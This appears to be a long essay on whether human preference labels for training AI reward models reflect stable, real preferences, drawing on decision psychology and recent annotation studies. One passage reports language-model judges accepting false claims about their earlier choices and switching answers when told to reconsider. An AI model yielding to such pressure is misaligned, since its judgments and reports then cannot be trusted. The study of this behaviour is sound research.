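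Robust methods that correct flipped labels assume that one of the two forced labels is right. That assumption can hold when annotators don't know which answer is better, although their votes may then be poor evidence of which label is right. If the answers are on a par or incomparable, neither is better, so reversing a label replaces one false verdict with another. The label could still accurately record which answer Nadia chose when she had to pick one, as long as nobody reads it as a claim about which answer is better.

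None of this shows that the two assisted-dying answers are on a par. Nadia thinks answer A is better and Daniel thinks answer B is, so both would reject the first step of the argument, and their disagreement is not evidence for it. But parity would explain how two people could disagree without either having a mistaken preference. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that one option is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and that the two are on a par if we may prefer either. If A and B are on a par, Nadia may prefer A and Daniel may prefer B. Each would be wrong only in claiming that their own answer is better, since that implies that the other person ought to prefer it too.

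### Why a single score cannot represent these cases

A reward model's scores are real numbers, so any two are either equal or ordered. Let f be the score of the frank answer, f⁺ the polished version's and g the gentle one's. If neither the frank nor the gentle answer is better, then f = g. The polished answer is better than the frank one, so f⁺ > f and therefore f⁺ > g, which makes the polished answer better than the gentle one. No three scores fit all of Nadia's judgments. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the general point that a single reward function presupposes a complete ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

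A reward model would distort such judgments even if it had unlimited data. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer the polished answer to the frank one, but they split 50 to 50 whenever the gentle answer is one of the two. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict that the polished answer beats the frank one only 79% of the time. They also predict that it beats the gentle answer 66% of the time, a preference that the annotators don't have. With β at 0.1 and an original model equally likely to give either answer, DPO would then make the polished answer about 750 times as likely as the gentle one. (These votes wouldn't prove that the answers are on a par, because people may simply find similar answers easier to compare.)

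Forced choices can also make a reasonable annotator look confused. Nadia prefers the polished answer to the frank one. If she also has to compare each with the gentle answer, she might choose the gentle answer over the polished one and the frank answer over the gentle one. Her choices would then form a cycle, which a robust method could treat as carelessness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises preference data because annotators usually can't say that two answers are incomparable.

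A developer could score candour and comfort separately, and rank one answer above another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. But Wang points out that this kind of method can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, or even from options where one is clearly preferable. If one answer had almost none of another's candour and only slightly more comfort, the two would still be unranked. Using a range of weights works better. If one answer ranks above another only when it wins at every weight on candour from 40% to 60%, the polished answer beats the frank one and neither beats the gentle one, as Nadia thought. The developer would still have to choose the range, and the same range could represent a vague standard, a set of permissible preferences or uncertainty about the right weight.

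## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Ruth already thought answer B was better when she clicked on A by mistake, so a robust method that changed her label to B would recover a preference she already had. Some annotators have no preference before they are asked. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that the way the question is asked influences which preference they form. If an annotator's label records a constructed preference of this kind, there may be no earlier preference for a robust method to recover.

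Much of the evidence comes from studies of bets and purchases, where researchers can use real money. Studies of political and moral opinions are closer to the assisted-dying comparison but harder to interpret.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

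- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more for it. But 127 of the students named a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The table shows the distribution of all the answers.

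| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain this, using a noise model much like the one behind robust DPO. Suppose every student has a true preference in each pair, a share p of these preferences favour the safe bet, and each task reverses some answers at random, at its own flip rate. Whatever the two flip rates are, the shares in the table must then satisfy

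p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them.

In a smaller experiment, 14 students gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for money. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, six soon changed an answer. Three more changed one only after learning how someone could keep taking their points by repeatedly trading the two bets with them. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

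In an interview whose transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic circulated, a student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He also priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only the choice question would have shown a settled preference for the safe bet, while repeating only the pricing question would have shown one for the long shot. Repeating a question can therefore reveal slips like Ruth's, but not a conflict between two ways of asking.

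In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, not just students. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They paid one group according to their answers and another a fixed sum. When people chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time if their pay was fixed and 70% of the time if it depended on their answers. But fewer people chose the safe bet when their answers affected their pay, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all choices in both groups. Incentives didn't remove the effect, but it is doubtful that they made it worse.

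In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out which answers caused the reversals. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. Tversky and his colleagues would also offer them $5 for certain in place of either bet. Someone who takes the $5 over the long shot has overpriced it, having said it was worth $6. Overpriced long shots alone explained about 66% of the reversals, and underpriced safe bets alone explained 6%. Both errors occurred in 18%, and in the remaining 10% the choices formed a cycle. People probably overprice long shots because a price is an amount of money, so they start from the prize and don't lower it enough for the odds. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the "relative point value" when pricing.

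Under this explanation, people may still have had a preference before they were asked. In nine reversals out of ten, their choices were consistent with one another, so perhaps they preferred the safe bet all along and only the prices were wrong. This is encouraging for developers because preference labels are choices.

But people can also neglect relevant features of a bet when choosing. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34% when it had the smaller one. The relative size of the prizes made almost no difference to people's choices, although it strongly affected the prices they put on the bets.

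In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a preference reversal involving human lives. One road-safety programme would cost $55 million a year and reduce annual deaths to 500. Another would cost $12 million and reduce them to 570. About two-thirds of people chose the more expensive programme. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Over 90% of their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better. It isn't obvious which task distorted people's view of how much to spend on saving a life, or whether most of them had a view beforehand.

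### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

An irrelevant number can also affect how much people will pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

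The students may simply not have known what a keyboard was worth, so Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise before naming the payment they would need to hear it again. People first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. The gap remained after nine rounds, though both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer. In a third experiment, people's social security numbers influenced the price they set for hearing the noise but not how they ranked it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test.

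A preference label records only the order of the options, so an annotator might give dependable labels even if their ratings were arbitrary. But hardly anyone needs to think about whether a longer unpleasant noise is worse, and an order that people contest more might be easier to disturb. People can also be consistent because they remember their earlier answers. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will offer at least that for a rare one, whatever led them to accept the first price.

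Even the direction of a preference can depend on the question. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports experiments in which students were first asked either whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry or whether they would listen in return for payment. Students asked the first question then offered money to listen, while those asked the second demanded payment.

People may also judge things differently when they compare them than when they consider each alone. Ariely and colleagues describe a study with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged each candidate alone favoured the first, and people who saw them side by side preferred the second. The comparison may well be the better guide here, because it is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without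 another number to compare it with.

The original anchoring results now look unusually strong. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment with 78 students in a laboratory, using similar goods and computer-generated random numbers. The correlations between the arbitrary number and the price had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment, but all six were slightly below zero in the repeat. Selling prices showed a weak effect, and prices for simple lotteries showed none. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27, or 0.21 when the number was openly random. At 0.21, the number accounts for about 4% of the variation in prices. Financial incentives had no clear effect on the size of the bias.

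These results are consistent with people having a rough idea of what something is worth but no exact figure. Ariely and colleagues suggest that someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, and that the arbitrary number only affects where in that range their answer falls.

### Constructed or discovered?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that when people make a difficult decision, they usually work out a preference rather than look up a stored one. They use whatever method suits the task, and choosing an option calls for a different method than pricing it. On this view, a true preference may not exist before the person chooses or names a price. Slovic didn't think this about every preference, since someone who always drinks tea, for example, already prefers it before being asked.

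In 1996, Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people facing an unfamiliar decision often respond impulsively and inconsistently, but argued that practice, incentives and feedback help them understand the task and find out what they want. Their later choices reveal a stable preference that their first answers did not show. If Plott is right, preference reversal shows that beginners' answers may be a poor measure of a preference they already have.

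Some market experiments support him. Preference reversal survived Grether and Plott's changes to the original method (Collins and James 2015), but later experiments reduced it. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox 1996), people sold bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, the usual reversals were no more common than the opposite kind. Field evidence comes from a related effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two similar souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Inexperienced collectors usually kept what they had, while dealers and experienced collectors swapped nearly half the time. People with steadier preferences may be more likely to become dealers, though, so experience might not be the whole cause.

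Market prices may also stabilize for reasons that have little to do with people discovering their own preferences. Ariely and colleagues mention that people in the earlier bet auctions adjusted their bids toward the market price. They then had groups of six to eight students bid for payment to hear the unpleasant noise. Over nine rounds the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from different arbitrary numbers stayed far apart. The average payment was 59 cents in the groups that started from a dollar and 8 cents in those that started from 10 cents. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought its members were discovering how much avoiding the noise was worth to them.

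Moral and political judgments rarely get even this much feedback. Someone who buys a bad wine can taste the mistake, but someone who votes to legalise assisted dying usually sees no result of their own vote, and nobody lives through the same years both with and without the law. Doctors and bereaved relatives do learn from experience, and some change their minds, but they mostly learn how people die and how families behave. It is less clear that experience could teach them how much a dying person's choice should count against someone else's safety.

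Argument might provide a different kind of feedback. A friend could point out that Nadia's view of assisted dying conflicts with her view of another law, and she could then revise one of them. If this worked as practice does in Plott's account, professional philosophers should be less sensitive to irrelevant details than other people. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the wording and order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers about as much as other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the study. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that practice in moral argument is enough, at least for the artificial dilemmas they used. (Annotators may get feedback from their employer, but it mainly teaches them what the employer wants.)

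### Opinions that change between interviews

Political scientists had met a similar problem several years before Lichtenstein and Slovic reported preference reversals. In 1964 Philip Converse analysed the answers that the same Americans had given to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Answers to a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business differed no more after four years than after two. They should have differed more if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

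The clearest non-attitudes are opinions about things that don't exist. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third said whether they were for or against repealing it. Far fewer did so when they were first asked whether they had an opinion. Converse's interviewers had also allowed people to say they had no opinion, yet many who gave one later changed sides. A "no preference" button would therefore catch some non-attitudes among annotators, but probably not all of them.

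Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same interviews were compatible with almost perfectly stable opinions. If the questions were vague, people with settled views could give answers that didn't match those views. These errors would make any two interviews differ by the same amount, however much time passed between them. Achen also found that education and interest in politics explained little of the instability. He reasoned that if the instability came from people without opinions, uninformed people should have been much less consistent than informed people, so he blamed the questions.

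The two explanations are very hard to tell apart. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, and 70% of people give the same answer in any two interviews. On Converse's account, 40% of people could have fixed views while the other 60% answer at random. On Achen's, everyone could have a fixed view and misreport it 18% of the time. Both accounts predict that 55% of people will give the same answer in all three interviews. With a fourth interview, the predictions would differ only slightly, at 47.5% on Converse's account and 44.5% on Achen's. But the difference between the accounts is large for a robust method, because everyone in Achen's population has a correct label and only 40% of people in Converse's do.

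John Zaller offered a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold considerations on each side of an issue rather than a finished opinion, and that they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. In support of this, Zaller and Stanley Feldman found that people who mentioned conflicting considerations were less consistent from one interview to the next.

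Suppose Elena, another annotator, has ten considerations about assisted dying, seven favouring autonomy and three favouring protection. When she compares the two answers, three considerations come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will choose A, the answer favouring autonomy, 82% of the time. If the prompt mentions elderly people who feel like a burden, one consideration favouring protection always comes to mind, along with two of the others at random. She will then choose A only 58% of the time. She constructs her answer when asked, and an irrelevant change of wording can reverse it. Her answer is still evidence about her, since someone with seven considerations favouring protection would choose A much less often.

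On Zaller's account, a single label is a noisy sample from a mixed set of views. A developer who wanted Elena's correct label could ask her many times in neutral wording and take the majority answer. But her occasional choices of B would reflect views she also holds, rather than slips like Ruth's.

### Choice blindness and repeated moral judgments

Even a good explanation of an annotator's choice may not show a real preference behind the label. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the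 rejected woman had.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral views in 2012. In a Swedish park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 statements, some general principles and others about current controversies. The researchers rigged the form so that two statements were later reversed while the ratings stayed the same. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had recorded minutes earlier.

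These results undermine people's explanations but show much less about their original answers. A person can prefer one face, forget which it was and trust the experimenter's card. Some people may also have been too polite to object to the altered form. To show that there was no preference to begin with, the researchers would need evidence that people choose differently when they see the same pair again without a trick. Strandberg and colleagues later found that false feedback about political views could still affect people's answers a week afterwards, so even a real preference may be easy to replace.

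Asking people the same moral question more than once gives more direct evidence. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, harming one person would save several. Many ratings changed between sessions, but a rating can change without crossing between wrong and permissible, and then the preference label would stay the same.

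Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, avoided this difficulty in 2024 by asking participants to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw the same pairs in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases they changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. That rate is too high to ignore, but far lower than random answering would produce. Participants may have been more consistent because they remembered their earlier answers, since the cases were repeated often in a short period. Still, most of them seem to have had a definite leaning on most of the cases.

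A person can have a real leaning even if the wording of the question affects their answers. Elena usually chooses A under either wording, so it is reasonable to say she leans toward A, even though the wording changes how often she chooses it. With the road-safety programmes, by contrast, most people favoured the expensive one when they chose between the two and the cheap one when they filled in a cost. Anyone who wants a correct label for that comparison has to decide which way of asking should count, and collecting more answers of either kind won't help them decide.

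## How stable are the judgments of people who rate AI answers?

Few datasets record one person judging the same AI answer twice, so there is little direct evidence of how stable annotators' judgments are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-repeats in two public datasets and concluded that many annotation responses may not reflect real preferences. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before working out how to combine them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, and expect problems mainly with unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden judgments, which would include those about contested value questions.

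### Rating nearly the same thing twice

For the first dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them went on to hold conversations with 21 language models, often about their values or something controversial. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For the second dataset, described in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests to an AI system, and the raters saw no answers. As with the ratings of moral dilemmas, an unstable rating in either dataset does not always mean an unstable preference label.

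Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They paired two prompts if the same person had rated both and their similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

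The PluriHarms figure includes many differences that the researchers expected. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of these prompt pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, while the other asks for days of abuse and details of the injuries. In about 106 cases, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The paper's closer analysis treats these ratings as consistent, but the 15-point rule counts them as inconsistent. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the counts.) Counting these cases as consistent would lower the rate of inconsistency from 35.7% to about 20%.

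The three equivalent pairs are better evidence that wording matters. People rated the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart 24% of the time when the prompts were about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% when they were about reverse-engineering software, and 5% when they were harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some people may have seen a real difference. In one reactor prompt, the user asks how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and in the other, how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second might sound slightly less like sabotage, but that hardly justifies a difference of 100 points.

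More than half of the supposed inconsistencies in the PRISM figure are ratings of different answers, although the answers may have been very similar. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

An appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain why there are 64 times as many pairs. The rate barely differs between loosely similar prompts (54.0%) and identical ones (54.8%), which is odd if people are misjudging things that are alike. A likely explanation is that many of these pairs are different models' answers to a single prompt. Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four such answers at once, and the point of the task was to rate them differently. The paper's claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs probably comes from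 this larger set.

### The 44 identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one person's ratings of the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these by content type and likely cause.

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Misread or misunderstood task | Real but unsettled preference |
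|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. Another participant rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

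The 44 cases can't show how common such reversals are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also inferred the causes partly from the content. They cite their finding that every greeting was a non-attitude as support for their categories, but this largely follows from their view that nobody has preferences about greetings. Only four cases were value-laden, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. The evidence that preferences were missing altogether therefore comes from small talk and factual answers, such as an explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

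In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have rated both copies of an answer on the same occasion. After the first exchange in each conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and the model could have produced the same text twice. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and it replied that it was happy to have given tips on investing. The two identical replies received 100 and 50. The participant more likely saw them together than had the same conversation twice.

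The rating of 50 also may not reflect a real judgment. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of ratings at 50, the slider's starting position, which they attribute to people not moving it. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a rating of exactly 50. Someone who rated one copy of a reply and ignored the other would seem to have completely changed their mind. Unmoved sliders can't fully explain the three ratings of the greeting, which must have come from at least two screens, but the greeting might have looked worse on one screen because it appeared beside a friendlier reply.

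A proper test of stability would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. If the items were comparisons, the repeats would supply the data that Saravanan and colleagues need to measure persistent disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the test would still miss differences between annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but in their own way.

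### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers measured inconsistency differently for this analysis. They used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

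But a careful annotator could also have a ratio near 1. Suppose there are five prompts about self-harm and five about money, and each set runs from harmless to dangerous. Ruth rates every self-harm prompt 90 and every money prompt 10. Nadia judges each prompt by what it asks for, and her ratings in each set are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Ruth's ratio is 0, which makes her look perfectly consistent, while Nadia's is about 1.1, which makes her look slightly worse than random. The real prompts varied in much the same way, because Li and colleagues deliberately covered the whole range from benign to harmful and included many borderline cases.

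The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also needs correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half of annotators disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half disagreed on 11. The published figure seems to add the two counts together, but removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

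Some of those changes could be due to chance. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Drawing many panels reduces this problem, but the paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the annotators were divided at random.

Even 11% would matter in a safety dataset, as would the direction in which the verdicts move. Ghafouri and colleagues describe inconsistency as biased toward permissive judgments, but without an independent measure of harm, their measure of consistency could equally be biased toward strict annotators. A developer who used this filter would probably get a more cautious model, and might think the data had simply become cleaner. (Filters based on agreement with a majority or with researchers can also favour one outlook.) Demographic checks would probably miss the change, because age, education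 and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves the trained model.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments with photographs to AI answers. Fifty people each judged 20 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain why. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the explanation did not mention any mistake. The 18 explanations that did came from 11 people.

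In one comparison, about why people call Lucifer the morning star, a participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Participants were counted as detecting a swap only if they explicitly said that the displayed answer was the wrong one, so someone who only criticised that answer was counted as having missed it. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of these participants detected no swaps at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

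As in the photograph experiments, people who failed to notice a swap may have had no real preference or may have forgotten which option they chose. Forgetting would be understandable, since they had just read two unfamiliar texts and could no longer see both. The texts could also be quite similar, since Wu excluded only pairs that were almost identical. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered what they liked about it. Others readily defended the answer they had rejected, perhaps because they saw little difference between the two.

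Asking people to choose again without a swap would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu's participants judged each pair only once. Under either explanation, the swap didn't affect the preference label, because people chose before it happened. The experiment casts more doubt on checking labels by asking annotators to explain them, because a reviewer who read the praise for the Lucifer answer would have thought the participant had chosen it deliberately.

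AI judges can be unreliable in similar ways. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some of them relied on seeing their earlier reasoning to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see that reasoning and 52% of the time when it couldn't. When Wu instead told models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

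### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Wu also tested whether developers would notice if many of their labels were wrong, by training two reward models on Anthropic's data with up to half of the labels reversed at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and for the larger one, when 33% were.

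The Bradley–Terry model explains much of this. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and chance reverses 20% of the labels. Then 62% of the recorded labels favour A, and the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A still scores higher, so accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, doesn't change. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model ranks answers badly.

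Wu's next test did find worse rankings. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu then scored these picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Smaller gaps alone can't explain this, because the top pick also depends only on the order. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of answers available, as is bound to happen when a model picks the answer it scores highest.

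Reversing labels on close calls did far more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, both models lost nearly all of the signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If annotators are least stable on close calls, random reversals may understate the harm from unstable labels.

Neither experiment shows how many real labels are wrong. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but they may have had different tastes from the original annotators. The test with 64 answers treats the original labels as correct, including any that were mistakes, so it shows only what happens when labels differ from them.

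### Changing preferences by changing the task

If people form some preferences while answering, developers could try to influence how those preferences form. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people that the car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short routes.

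There are at least two sensible ways to compare the routes. One is by the points each has earned so far, and the other is by how far each departs from the best possible play. A detour for a coin may earn more points now but leave the car further from its destination. An algorithm that learns from these comparisons relies on an assumption about which method people use, and it can learn the wrong goal if that assumption is wrong.

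Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare routes by the method the algorithm assumed. Showing people the relevant totals for each route and training them in the method both had significant effects. Changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" had significant effects only for some methods and versions of the game. Training didn't always carry over to a new game. People trained to add up points kept doing so, but those trained to compare routes with the best possible play used that method no more than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that learning both the harder method and a new game tired them out.

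The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the goals behind them. Everyone had learned the same scoring rule for the game, so an algorithm trained on better labels should play better by that rule. Training people to compare routes with the best possible play helped the algorithm. Training people to add up points made their choices fit the assumed method more closely, but the algorithm then performed comparatively poorly. Labels can therefore fit a model of preferences better without becoming more useful for finding out what people want.

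There is no agreed scoring rule for checking judgments about assisted dying. Suppose a developer asked, "Which answer shows more respect for a dying person's choices?" Nearly everyone, including Daniel, would choose A, and they would probably choose it again a week later. Their judgments would pass tests of consistency, and a robust method would correct hardly any labels. But they would agree because the question leaves out the protection of vulnerable people, which is Daniel's main reason for preferring B.

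Other changes to the question can improve measurement. Telling annotators that the prompt is about terminally ill adults clarifies what they should judge without dictating how much autonomy matters, so Daniel and Nadia could still give different answers. Annotators may also need to know whether to choose the answer they like or the one they want AI systems to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed their responses would train a system.

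A company can reasonably train annotators to agree if it wants them to apply its own policy, but it can't then use their agreement as evidence that people prefer the answers its policy favours.

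## Can a true preference be defined by removing mistakes?

Wording, memory and the other answer on the screen can affect an annotator's choice. A developer could try to remove these influences and treat whatever remains as the annotator's true preference. Economists face a similar problem, because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and they infer those preferences from people's choices. If cafeteria customers take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, their choices don't reveal which they prefer.

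Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes, an approach usually called preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe mistake-free choices as those people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. If this approach worked for annotators, each would have a correct label even when their actual choices conflicted.

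### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious version. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that can affect a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to which option is better. Examples include the order of the options and an arbitrary number people see beforehand. Option X ranks above option Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available, under any conditions the analyst accepts.

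Suppose Elena's choices depend on which considerations come to mind. She judges the two assisted-dying answers and a third answer, C, which misstates the current law. Sometimes her prompt is neutral, and sometimes it mentions elderly people who feel like a burden.

| Answers available | Elena's choice with the neutral prompt | Elena's choice with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
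| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

Elena never chooses C when A or B is available, so A and B both rank above C. But she chooses A over B with one prompt and B over A with the other, so the rule doesn't rank them against each other. On this account, any comparison with C has a correct label for her, but the comparison between A and B does not.

The rule never produces a cycle, even if someone's choices between pairs do. Nadia's forced choices among the gentle, polished and frank answers to the bereaved user formed a cycle, in which she chose the frank answer over the gentle one. Any choice from all three would break this cycle. If she picks the gentle answer, for example, she has chosen it when the frank answer was available, so the frank answer no longer ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any rule that ranks more pairs than theirs will sometimes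 imply that a person could have done better than an option they chose.

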